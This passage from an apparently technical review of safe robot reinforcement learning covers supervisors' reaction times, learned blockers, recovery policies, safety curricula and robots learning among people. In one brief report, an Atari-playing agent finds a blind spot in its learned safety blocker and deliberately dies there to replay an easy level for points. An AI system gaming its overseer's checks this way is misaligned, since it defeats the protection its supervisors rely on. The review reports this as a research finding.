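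Unlike HIL-SERL, Res-HIL penalises the robot when the operator has to step in. The last three actions before a takeover lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points. Success earns 10 points, so these penalties are only a weak signal of which actions led to trouble. The penalty is also no larger for a near miss with a person than for a bad grip on a cable.

### Learning in a corridor with people

All of these arms learned to handle objects. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a wheeled delivery robot in a corridor 20 m long and 2.5 m wide while people walked around, sometimes straight across the robot's path. This is the least common of the three settings, a real robot learning with people nearby.

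The robot started without demonstrations, simulated practice or a reward. It received camera images and chose a speed and a turning rate five times a second, while a supervisor with a joystick could take over. Their method, PVP4Real, treats each takeover as a judgement on two actions. The program trains its value estimate to make

$$\big[Q(s,a_h)-1\big]^2+\big[Q(s,a_n)+1\big]^2$$

as small as possible, where $a_h$ is the supervisor's action and $a_n$ is the one the policy wanted. The supervisor's choice moves towards +1 and the overruled choice towards −1. Other updates spread these values to neighbouring moments and train the policy to copy the supervisor. The robot can therefore learn that an action was bad without carrying it out.

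Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time. Peng and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each skill. The robot got past fixed obstacles in 85% of trials and past a walking person in 90%, and it stopped in all 20 trials when someone suddenly stepped into view. A policy that only imitated a similar amount of human driving succeeded in 50%, 45% and 60% of trials, respectively. Stopping in all 20 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

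The experiment by Peng and colleagues shows that a robot can learn useful behaviour among people in a few minutes. They did not publish the number of takeovers or physical contacts during training on the real robot, so the experiment does not show how often the supervisor prevented a collision or whether any collisions occurred.

### How far does the robot go before anyone reacts?

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues had a person oversee programs learning to play video games. In one slowed-down game, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds on average to judge each frame. If a robot's supervisor takes the same time to notice a problem and press stop, an arm moving at 1 m/s will travel 80 cm before it starts to brake. Braking evenly over 0.3 seconds adds another 15 cm. The table compares this supervisor with an automatic system that reacts in 0.1 seconds. It uses the formula for separation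 distance given earlier and assumes a person is walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s.

| Arm speed | What triggers the stop | Distance the arm travels | Gap needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | Automatic system | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |
| 1 m/s | Supervisor | 0.95 m | 2.71 m |
| 0.25 m/s | Automatic system | 0.03 m | 0.31 m |
| 0.25 m/s | Supervisor | 0.21 m | 1.61 m |

Two people at the same worktable are rarely 1.6 m apart, let alone 2.7 m, so a supervisor can prevent a collision only by anticipating it. This is difficult when an exploring robot varies its actions at random. Slowing the arm helps less than it would with an automatic stop, because most of the gap still needed is the distance the other person walks while the supervisor reacts.

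People are also inconsistent about when they would step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*GAINS*, 2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot arms failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, in which time an arm moving at 1 m/s travels over three metres. Both operators may well react faster and more consistently when an arm is about to hit someone than when it is failing at a task, so these figures are better evidence about corrections than about emergency stops.

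The inconsistency also affects learning. Res-HIL penalizes the last three actions before the operator intervenes, which span 0.43 seconds at seven actions per second. If the operator hesitates for a second, the penalty misses the action that caused the trouble and applies to later actions instead.

Zhang and colleagues have the robot predict a range of outcomes for each action instead of one average. The robot then picks the action whose worst predicted outcomes are least bad. When they removed this cautious choice in a simulated box-pushing task with no people, the robot committed an average of 28 more safety violations during training, such as leaving the workspace or moving too fast.

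### Watching for something that rarely happens

The programs in *Trial without Error* learned to play three Atari games, and the researchers defined an event in each game as a catastrophe. In *Pong*, for example, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. A second program, the blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over.

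This prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, where the player can die in more varied ways, it cut deaths from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames. An earlier blocker had done much worse. After 16 million frames, the learner found a spot at the top of the screen where the blocker didn't detect the danger, and it got killed there so it could replay an easy level for points. The researchers then found mistakes in the human labels. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

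Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

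The same arithmetic gives a discouraging result for robots. If an arm receives five commands a second and attempts something dangerous once in 100,000 commands, the supervisor sees a dangerous attempt about every five and a half hours. Collecting 120 examples takes 83 eight-hour days, and on most days the supervisor intervenes only once or twice.

The supervisor can't safely leave once the robot seems to have learned to avoid a danger. A program that had mastered *Pong* still tried to enter a forbidden zone about once in 100 episodes, because further learning kept overwriting what it had learned about the danger. The attempts stopped only when researchers switched off both learning and random variation in its actions.

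A person who supervises a machine that usually works can stop paying attention. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber, with a safety operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the operator had failed to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. According to the investigators, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

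The car was not learning as it drove, so the crash is evidence about monitoring rather than exploration. The investigators also blamed Uber's supervision of its operators. The company had cut the crew from two people to one, rarely checked recordings of what operators were doing, and had no adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails.

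Operators are less likely to lose focus early in training, when the robot makes mistakes all the time and they may control the arm for a third of the session. Inattention becomes more likely as the policy improves and systems like UniIntervene take over routine corrections, because the operator is left waiting for the rare dangerous mistakes. Reducing the operator's workload may therefore make the operator worse at emergency stops. This is a reason to rely on a shield or a speed limit in emergencies and use people for corrections, where a late response usually only wastes time.

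### Reaching in to reset the scene

Resets can put the supervisor in more danger than anything else in the session. The operator of a SpaceMouse can sit out of the arm's reach, but someone picking up a dropped plug or putting back a cable must reach into the space where the robot moves. If each attempt and each reset takes 10 seconds, a person reaches in 270 times in a 90-minute session. Locking the robot before each reset would add about 22 minutes if it took five seconds each time, so the person would be strongly tempted to skip it.

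Developers can avoid some reset work by choosing tasks that are easy to undo. Luo and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted before its latch closed, so that the card would come out easily. They programmed reset movements for some tasks, but the operator reset the scene by hand for others, such as picking up and plugging in a loose USB cable.

A robot can also learn to do its own resets. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and another to return everything to the starting state. Before the robot takes an action, the program estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If a successful reset earns 1 point and a failed one earns nothing, this estimate is roughly the probability that the reset would succeed. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the program cancels the action and runs the reset policy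 instead. A person has to help only after several resets in a row have failed.

In a simple grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as it did under ordinary training, and a simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many. But the reset policy has learned little at the start, so the robot can still enter a state that it can't undo.

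All these experiments took place in simulation without people, and their assumption that reversible actions are safe holds less well around people. An arm can hit someone in the ribs and then return to its starting position. Unless the reset reward includes the person's condition, the reset counts as a success.

### Recovery policies and robots that catch robots

This approach is better suited to preventing falls, because the robot can measure how close it is to toppling. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the recovery policy that helped Google's 12.7 kg four-legged robot stay upright. The policy took over if the robot's body was too low or too high, leaned by more than about 15 degrees, or moved or rolled sideways too fast. On the real robot, it kept control for one second at a time. The learner lost a point for each step under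 the recovery policy's control, which encouraged it to stay balanced.

| Skill | Training on the real robot | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end |

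An earlier method, which used a neural network to predict falls, also avoided falling in the first round of the narrow-footed walk. But its recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, which left the learner little chance to practise.

Half an hour without a fall doesn't rule out falls. In simulation, a heavier robot trained with the same approach fell in 2.46% of episodes of the narrow-footed walk and 7.19% of episodes of two-legged balancing. Having the recovery policy take over earlier reduced falls but also lowered the reward, in one case by more than half.

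The recovery policy also protects only against falling. When the robot loses its balance on two legs, it catches itself by putting its lifted legs down and outwards, as Yang describes. It could kick someone standing close by, and the recovery would still count as a success. The robot's automatic walk back to its starting place does help people, since nobody has to come near to carry it.

Handing over control can also distort learning. Some common training methods assume that the policy chose every action in an episode, so they credit or blame it for what the recovery policy did. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct this by adjusting the policy only for its own actions:

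$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t\in\mathcal{M}]\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,R\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of states in which the learner has control, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, and $R$ is the total reward for the whole episode, including recoveries. Three simulated robots fell between 21 and 255 times less often during training with the full method than with ordinary learning. The method requires a working recovery controller from the start, and on one of the robots 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall.

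A second robot can catch one that can't keep itself from falling. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), Hu, Shi and colleagues attached a small humanoid to a robot arm with elastic ropes. The arm supports the humanoid while it learns, catches it when it falls and sets it upright for the next attempt, so nobody has to lift it. Liu and colleagues, who developed AutoSERL, object that such systems often need special hardware and complex coordination between robots. People nearby also have two machines to avoid. Because the arm has to move quickly to catch a falling humanoid, it needs its own safeguards against hitting people.

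## Can the danger be introduced in stages?

A safety curriculum is meant to limit the harm a robot can do while it learns. A developer might start a robot arm behind a light curtain, then let it work slowly beside one person, and raise its speed only after it has behaved well for some time. Most robot curricula are instead *task curricula*, which order tasks from easy to hard so that the robot learns faster. This ordering doesn't necessarily limit harm, because a task can be easy to learn and still dangerous.

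### Easier tasks aren't always safer

Li, Lu and Meng (2021), in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation via Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot to cross an area 8 m wide among five people who didn't make way for it. When it started with all five, it hardly ever reached its goal. When it practised with one person first, it succeeded in 97% of tests with five people and collided in 3%. But the curriculum did nothing to prevent collisions during training. A collision just ended the episode, and the robot moved randomly for the first 3,000 episodes. Robots that learned from demonstrations, without a curriculum, had no collisions in 500 tests.

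Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, also changed the simulated crowd halfway through training. They wanted the finished robot to cope better with unfamiliar crowds, which is again a different goal from protecting the people it practises with.

A task curriculum can even increase violations, as *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simulated maze. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, its final goals are along the top, and there are danger zones in between. An existing curriculum program moves the practice goals towards the final ones as the robot improves, but it doesn't take the danger zones into account, so it puts many practice goals inside them. The robot then has to either enter the zones or fail the task.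 Similarly, if an arm at a worktable has to reach a shelf behind a seated person, a goal halfway to the shelf may be at the person's shoulder.

Koprulu and colleagues' own program first chooses goals the robot can reach with a low safety penalty, then goals that also earn it a high reward, and only then moves towards the final goals. In the maze, this leads the robot around the danger zones. They report fewer safety violations during training than with any other method they compared.

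Task curricula don't reliably improve learning either. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared training split equally between three levels of difficulty with training only on the hardest. The curriculum helped a simulated humanoid and a two-legged walker, and it helped a reaching arm with all but one of the training methods, but it didn't help a robot that had to reach goals among hazards. These comparisons evaluated finished policies. In a separate test without a curriculum, three of four methods exceeded a humanoid's speed budget during training, although all four finished within it.

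### A teacher that chooses the protection

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues designed a curriculum for safety. They compare it to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult ready to catch the child, and later with only knee and elbow pads.

The learning robot is the *student*, and a second program, the *teacher*, has a small library of protections. Each consists of a set of *trigger states*, which are states the teacher considers too dangerous for the student, and a *reset controller*, which moves the student from a trigger state to a safe one. Training goes as follows:

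1. The teacher selects a protection and keeps it for a whole stage.
2. The student practises the task. If it enters a trigger state, the reset controller takes over, and the program counts a rescue.
3. The teacher measures the student's average reward and its rate of rescues under that protection.
4. If the reward is high enough and the rescue rate is low enough, the teacher switches to the next protection. Otherwise, the student continues with the same one.
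5. When training ends, the teacher records how well the student does without protection. It uses the result to adjust the order of the protections and the thresholds for switching, then trains a new student.

The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task, but someone has to supply reset controllers that work. The same requirement makes recovery policies hard to build for humanoids.

A student could learn to rely on being rescued, so the teacher limits how often this may happen. Let $D$ be the set of unsafe states and $D_i$ the trigger states of protection $i$. The student maximises its reward subject to two limits:

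$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{visits to } D\big]\le\kappa_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{visits to } D_i\big]\le\tau_i .$$

Both are averages per episode, so the student solves a constrained problem of the kind described earlier. Without protection, its only safety limit is $\mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } D]\le\kappa$. An unsafe state ends the episode, so $\kappa$ is also the highest acceptable probability of failure.

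The first proposition, *eventual safety*, concerns what happens when the teacher removes the protection. Write $\Pi_i$ for the policies that meet both limits under protection $i$, and $\Pi$ for those that meet the original limit without it. Then

$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pi_i\subseteq\Pi .$$

If the limit on rescues plus the limit on failures under protection is no more than the acceptable failure rate, any policy that meets both limits is also safe enough without protection.

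Suppose a developer accepts failure in 5% of unprotected episodes, and sets $\tau_i=0.04$ and $\kappa_i=0.01$. In 1,000 protected episodes, a policy that meets these limits has on average at most 40 rescues and 10 failures. Without the protection, each episode would go as before until the robot first entered a trigger state. At worst, all 40 rescued episodes would end in failure, bringing the total to 50, or 5%. With $\tau_i=0.1$, the total could reach 110. If the developer accepts no failures at all, the protection can come off only once the student needs no rescues.

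The second proposition, *learning safety*, concerns the training itself. It requires that

$$D\subseteq D_i\quad\text{and}\quad P(s'\mid s,a)=0\ \text{ for every } s\notin D_i,\ s'\in D \text{ and action } a,$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The trigger states must include every unsafe state and surround them so completely that no single action can take the student from outside into danger. If they do, the student never reaches an unsafe state while learning, however bad its policy is.

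This is close to a shield's guarantee, and it is just as hard to meet around people. If an arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, and the program checks for trigger states every 0.2 seconds, the gap can shrink by 52 cm between checks. Every state with a smaller gap would have to be a trigger state, and the arm would need still more room to brake.

### Fewer failures in training

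Turchetta and colleagues tested their method in two simulations, neither of which included people. In the first, the student crosses a grid of 100 squares with holes in the ice, and one move in five goes sideways by accident. One protection returns the student to where it was a step earlier whenever it comes within one square of a hole, and a second does the same within two squares. A third sends it back to the start. The figures are averages for students tested without protection after 110,000 steps of training.

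| Protection during training | Failures in training | Success afterwards | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,076 | 76.8% | 4.33 |
| Back one step, within one square | 0 | 85.0% | 4.84 |
| Back one step, within two squares | 0 | 82.7% | 4.67 |
| Back to the start | 0 | 0% | −0.22 |
| Earlier curriculum method | 0 | 57.4% | 3.08 |
| Learned curriculum | 0 | 96.0% | 5.37 |

Students that always went back to the start never explored far enough to find the goal. Those that went back only one step found it, but stopped improving because mistakes set them back so little. The learned curriculum began with the one-step reset and later switched to the full reset.

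In the second simulation, the student lands a spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rough ground that it can't sense. One protection keeps the spacecraft in a narrow funnel above the pad, and the other allows a wider funnel. The protection was imperfect, so some landings still failed during the 1.5 million training steps.

| Protection during training | Failures in training | Success afterwards | Final reward |
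|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,251 | 88.5% | 225 |
| Narrow funnel | 0.9 | 72.7% | 187 |
| Wide funnel | 3.5 | 79.2% | 200 |
| Learned curriculum, narrow then wide | 1.7 | 89.2% | 236 |

Turchetta and colleagues describe the reduction in training failures as three orders of magnitude, although the averages in the table give a factor of about 740. Once trained, however, the landers were no safer than those trained without protection. They failed in about one unprotected attempt in ten, so 17 such attempts would on average produce as many failures as the entire protected training run.

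The teacher also needs many students, 30 in the grid and 140 with the spacecraft, and each would require a complete training run on a physical robot. Turchetta and colleagues suggest finding the curriculum in simulation and then using it on hardware. As a first step, they reused the spacecraft curriculum for students with noisy position sensors. These students failed 2.6 times on average during training, compared with 1,696 times without protection. The teacher still had their exact positions, which a laboratory could supply with motion capture.

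### Should the budget start strict or loose?

A developer without reset controllers can still change the cost budget during training. Most published schedules start with a loose budget and tighten it.

In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) use a small grid world to show why it can help to start with a loose safety limit and tighten it. A robot has to cross at least five squares of cold river to reach its goal, and may enter no more than five. With the limit fixed at five, two standard methods, CPO and a Lagrangian one, learned to stay at the start. When the limit began higher and gradually fell to five, both found the crossing. Lowering the limit gradually also led to final policies with higher rewards on the Safety Gym tasks.

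The price is extra cost during training. If the budget falls steadily from $d_0$ to $d$ over $B$ episodes, the total it allows is

$$\frac{B\,(d_0+d)}{2},$$

to which Shperberg and colleagues add an allowance for CPO's prediction errors. Over 1,000 episodes, a budget that falls from 50 to 25 allows 37,500 unsafe steps, compared with 25,000 for a fixed budget of 25. They intend the method for simulators and other places where violations during training do no harm.

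Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, used that schedule, lowering the cost limit from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps of simulated training. With a fixed budget, their robot earned less reward early on in an easy task and throughout a harder one, while costs differed much less. An arm receiving five commands a second would need 83 hours to complete those steps, all under a looser limit than the final one.

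Developers can also tie the schedule to the learner's behaviour. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) starts the budget at the policy's current cost and lowers it smoothly, because enforcing the final budget at once tends to make the cost spike. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) keeps the budget as close to its final value as it can while still letting the learner get enough reward to learn from.

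Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) did the opposite in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of five. They had noticed that stricter budgets led to smaller bursts of violations early in training, perhaps because a policy quickly learns to avoid the most dangerous actions. On simulated Safety Gym tasks, the rising budget generally produced a lower cost rate than PID-Lagrangian training with a fixed budget, for a similar reward. It also slowed learning, because the robot in effect had to learn a series of policies. The first burst of violations became smaller but didn't disappear, and Sootla and colleagues saw no way to remove it without knowing more about the robot's surroundings.

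For a robot near people, a rising budget makes more sense. It never exceeds the final limit, whereas a falling budget permits the most harm when the policy is worst. A developer could use a falling budget in simulation, where it helps the robot find a solution, and a rising one on the physical robot. The initial burst would still require a shield or a speed limit.

### From slow to fast and from empty to occupied

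Limits on speed, force and distance can also change in stages. Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark goes from loose limits to strict ones, lowering a humanoid's speed limit, for example, from 1.41 to 0.71 m/s, because a lower limit is harder to learn to keep to. But near people, a developer would want to start with the lowest speed.

How much the speed rises at each stage matters, because doubling it quadruples the energy of a contact. For the arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg, going from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s in one step would already push that energy past the limit for a blunt blow to the hand. With the braking assumed earlier, the arm also needs about 15 cm to stop from 1 m/s, compared with 1 cm from 0.25 m/s, so a policy that learned at the lower speed may start to brake much too late.

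Force limits can start in simulation. Hu and colleagues penalised their robot in simulation for large movements, abrupt changes, collisions and excessive force before it learned on hardware.

The obvious order is simulation, then an empty room, then a room with people. *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes part of this sequence for a mobile robot. The developers trained the policy in a simple simulator, requiring it to reach its goal only roughly at first and more precisely later. They then checked it in a more realistic simulator before running it on the real robot, where its behaviour still differed somewhat from the simulation. The robot wasn't exploring in this last stage, because the policy was already finished. Nagahisa and colleagues' pavement robot did learn on a real floor, but only among virtual pedestrians.

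Very few safety curricula have been tested on real robots. The experiments above with reset controllers and changing budgets all took place in simulation, and there seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which developers removed protection in stages while a robot learned beside people. Interest in automating curricula is growing, however. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes AI systems that prepare real practice stations for robots and use a robot's record to choose its next task. If that record contains only successes and failures, such a system could move a robot to the next stage even though it reaches its goal by passing too close to people.

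### What should a robot have to show before promotion?

Each promotion to the next stage removes protection in the situations where the policy has the least experience. A reset controller takes over before anything goes wrong, so the policy never learns what would have happened next. The spacecraft that trained only in the narrow funnel failed there only about once in 1.5 million steps, but crashed in 23% of landings without it.

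The usual solution is to move a robot to a more dangerous stage only when its measured performance is good enough, as Turchetta and colleagues' teacher does. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) began with a fixed sequence of increasingly dangerous environments, then developed a version that adapts to each learner's performance. Unlike the teacher, their method doesn't require a succession of earlier students, so it is more practical for a physical robot.

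To judge whether a robot is ready for a more dangerous stage, the developer needs to count how often the safeguards have to intervene. Injuries are not a useful measure, because good protection keeps them close to zero whatever the policy does. The policy must stay fixed during the count. If the robot will keep exploring in the next stage, it should vary its actions just as much during the test.

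The test should include the dangers of the next stage while the old protection is still in place. Before raising an arm's speed limit around people, a developer could run it at the new speed with the shield on and a padded dummy in place of a person. Ordinary episodes may rarely include the situations that matter most, such as someone reaching across the arm. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) addresses this by generating training scenarios in an order meant to strengthen a statistical safety guarantee. Even with well-chosen scenarios, showing that rescues are rare takes many trials.

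Some robots could never pass such a test. Even with a second check, the arm in Thumm and colleagues' 2023 experiments triggered its shield about once per episode. The first proposition would then limit failures without the shield to about one per episode, which guarantees nothing. Most of those overrides probably wouldn't have ended in a collision, but we can't tell from the count alone how many would have.

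That matters less if the shield can stay on after training. Turchetta and colleagues assume that protection ends with training, as it would if the shield depended on a laboratory's motion-capture system. A developer whose shield works outside the laboratory can leave it on permanently and introduce higher speeds, more people and sharper tools in stages.

The developer should also be able to return the robot to an earlier stage. The spacecraft's teacher could change protection only once, so it couldn't return to the narrow funnel if a student got worse in the wide one. Sootla and colleagues' controller lowers the budget again when costs rise. An arm's speed limit could likewise drop back to the previous stage's limit as soon as rescues become more frequent.

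## Where have robots learned among people?

A few research groups and companies have used experience gathered around people to change a robot's policy, but most retrained the policy later on recordings. Only a handful of robots have updated their policy while people walked past, and those were wheeled robots learning to get through corridors and halls. Robot arms trained with HIL-SERL also learn with somebody in the room, but that person is an operator who can stay out of reach except during resets.

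### Sorting waste in occupied offices

Herzog and colleagues ran the largest of these projects, the waste-sorting fleet. Each robot had a wheeled base, a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. Over 24 months, 23 robots served 30 waste stations in three office buildings. The office workers had no connection with the project and threw away their rubbish as usual, often in the wrong bin. The robots then moved it to the right one. The robots made 3,803 visits to the stations, and the full training set contained 9,527 hours of robot experience.

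Most of that experience came from "robot classrooms", where 20 robots practised at 20 waste stations of their own. At first they followed a hand-written program that picked something up about 20% of the time. Later they also used policies trained in simulation. The robots almost never completed a full sort by accident, so they practised 15 tasks of varying difficulty and began to succeed at simple grasping long before they could sort. The classrooms produced 540,000 episodes in four months, while the offices supplied 32,500, about 6% of the combined total. Episodes averaged one minute, so the office share comes to about 540 hours, or roughly one day of sorting for each robot.

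The developers mainly learned from the offices what the robots needed to practise. When the same mix of rubbish kept turning up there, they recreated it in the classrooms, where the robots could try sorting it many times with no office workers around. In classroom tests, the final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects, compared with 67% for a policy trained only in simulation.

Each robot's policy stayed fixed while it sorted waste among office workers. The fleet collected data for a week, people labelled the episodes as successes or failures, and engineers trained a new policy on all the data gathered so far. They chose the version that scored best on recorded episodes and deployed it to the robots. That score measured how well a policy would sort waste, not how safe it would be.

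The robot's choice of movements in the offices was still partly random. About once a second, it drew 128 random movements and scored each one by its estimated chance of success. It then drew another 128 around the best 13 and made the highest-scoring movement. Its behaviour therefore varied slightly from one attempt to the next, but it always chose a movement that it rated highly.

The developers also limited those random movements. The gripper had to stay in a box above the waste trays, and the base had to stay in a rectangle in front of the station. The controller cut a movement short before any part of the robot except its fingers would touch something on a 3D map built from its depth sensors. All motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of 0.7 kg. Separate navigation software drove the robots between stations, so they never learned to move through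 a building by trial and error.

Seven newtons is far below the 50 newtons that Mulkana and colleagues allowed on a person's palm. But a sensor at the wrist can't detect a blow from the elbow or the base, and it stops the arm only after contact. The box above the trays is also where an office worker reaches to throw something away. Herzog and colleagues present these measures as a way to prevent damage to the robot and its surroundings, and don't describe predicting where a person might move next.

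They publish no count of contacts with people. Their main measure in the offices is contamination, the weight of waste in the wrong bin, which fell by 53%, 52% and 39% in three deployments. Even a count of zero contacts in 3,803 visits would have been useful, because we could then be 95% confident that fewer than about one visit in 1,270 leads to a contact.

How many people the robots met is also unclear. The three deployments lasted 165, 160 and 104 days, which matches the 14 months the paper gives elsewhere as the total. The visits listed for them add up to only 343, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 3,803. The first two deployments took place during the pandemic, when the buildings were much emptier than usual.

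### Learning to pass people in corridors

In *SELFI*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024) let a wheeled robot keep learning among ordinary passers-by. It drove laps in three parts of one building: an entrance and café area, a busy office entrance, and a loop of narrow corridors and desks. In each place it learned for 15 laps or two hours, whichever came first. While the robot drove, a workstation trained the policy and sent the robot a new version about once a minute.

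The robot was already competent when it started. Its policy had learned from 80 hours of recorded driving that included more than 4,000 encounters with people. To avoid losing that competence in the first few minutes, the program judged each plan by the sum of two scores,

$$Q(s,\tau)=J(s,\tau)+\bar{Q}(s,a).$$

Here $\tau$ is the robot's plan for its next eight moves and $a$ is the first of them. $J$ is the score that the policy had already learned to maximise, calculated from a model of the building and of how pedestrians move. $\bar{Q}$ is a correction learned from experience on site. It starts close to zero, so the robot at first drove much as it had before, with some random noise added to its commands for exploration.

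The on-site reward included penalties of 0.3 for each collision the robot's bumper detected and 0.1 for coming within half a metre of a pedestrian. Operators could take over when the robot needed help, but Hirose and colleagues did not always watch or follow it during training, so that pedestrians would behave naturally. Interventions fell steadily and had almost stopped by the fifteenth lap. With two other learning methods, they rose over the first few laps before falling.

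The researchers then tested the trained policies over five laps in each place. This time the pedestrians were participants who walked along set paths and slowed down or stopped if the robot got in their way. The figures are averages per lap.

| Method | Collisions with pedestrians | Interventions | Seconds too close to someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFI | 0.20 | 0.27 | 8.0 |
| Same starting policy, trained further on $J$ alone | 0.80 | 0.73 | 18.0 |
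| Conventional planner, no learning | 1.33 | 0.73 | 21.5 |
| Residual learning (a learned correction added to each command) | 3.20 | 2.07 | 28.7 |

Over the 15 laps, that works out to 3 collisions with pedestrians for SELFI and 48 for residual learning. Hirose and colleagues give no collision counts for the training itself or for the policy before it learned on site, so their results show that interventions fell with learning but don't show how much collisions fell.

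People also shared the building with a learning robot for longer than the two-hour sessions. While looking for good training settings, the researchers collected another 50 hours of experience in the café area. They trained the competing methods in the building too. Even after training, one of these needed ten interventions per lap in the café area and hit pedestrians twice per lap.

In *DR-MPC*, Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained a small wheeled robot around up to four people, all of whom were familiar with it. The policy was not trained in simulation. It learned from 3.75 hours of driving, spread over about 15 hours because the researchers had to charge batteries and reposition the robot. They also paused after every 100 seconds of driving to let the training catch up.

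Their robot started with a conventional controller that followed a set path and took no account of people. Each command was a mixture of that controller's choice and the learned one:

$$a=\alpha\,a_{\text{learned}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{path}},\qquad \alpha=\min\big(1,\max(0,\ \alpha_{\text{raw}}+\tanh\beta)\big).$$

The network output $\alpha_{\text{raw}}$, a number between 0 and 1. The other term, $\beta$, started at −0.8, which made $\tanh\beta$ about −0.66. So at first the learned action could make up at most 34% of any command, and it had no influence unless $\alpha_{\text{raw}}$ was above 0.66. As training raised $\beta$ towards zero, the network gained more control.

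A second safeguard applied only in unfamiliar situations, meaning those with too few similar ones in the robot's memory. The robot predicted the next two seconds, assuming that everyone would keep walking as before. If its chosen action would bring it too close to someone, it took a safer one instead.

This resembles a safety curriculum, since protection decreases as the robot gains experience. But a situation becomes familiar through repetition, whether or not the robot has learned to handle it safely. In simulation, safety alerts temporarily rose as more situations became familiar. On the real robot, the policy also got worse during exploration before it improved.

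Han and colleagues count these safety alerts, not collisions. The robot raises an alert when it gets so close to a person that a collision is likely. In six test runs, the finished policy averaged 0.3 alerts per run (about two in total), while the simple rule it started out matching averaged 1.0 (six in total). With so few alerts, the difference could be due to chance, though the finished policy also reached its goal about 7% faster. Policies trained in simulation averaged 0.5 to 0.7 alerts per run and left the permitted corridor much more often.

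The most recent work on learning at the site still uses simulated people. In September 2026, the team behind the pavement robot described earlier published a way to narrow exploration: Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, start with a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into an action. They keep that network fixed and train a second, smaller policy to choose the noise:

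$$w_t\sim\pi^{w}(s_t),\qquad a_t=\pi_{\text{dp}}(s_t,w_t).$$

Ordinary exploration adds noise to the command itself, which can produce movements that no sensible policy would make. Here every value of $w$ produces a movement that the fixed network $\pi_{\text{dp}}$ could already have made, and that network learned only from successful simulated journeys. The robot therefore doesn't have to try random swerves to discover, for instance, that people in one building keep left. But the robot can't learn any movement outside the fixed network's range.

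Nagahisa and colleagues tested their method on a physical robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, which learned for 500 episodes among five virtual pedestrians. The robot's success rate stayed close to that of the starting policy while it learned to keep left or right. A competing method that adds corrections to the commands earned a higher reward, but its success rate dropped substantially while it learned to keep left. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested learning among actual pedestrians.

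### Homes, shops and factories

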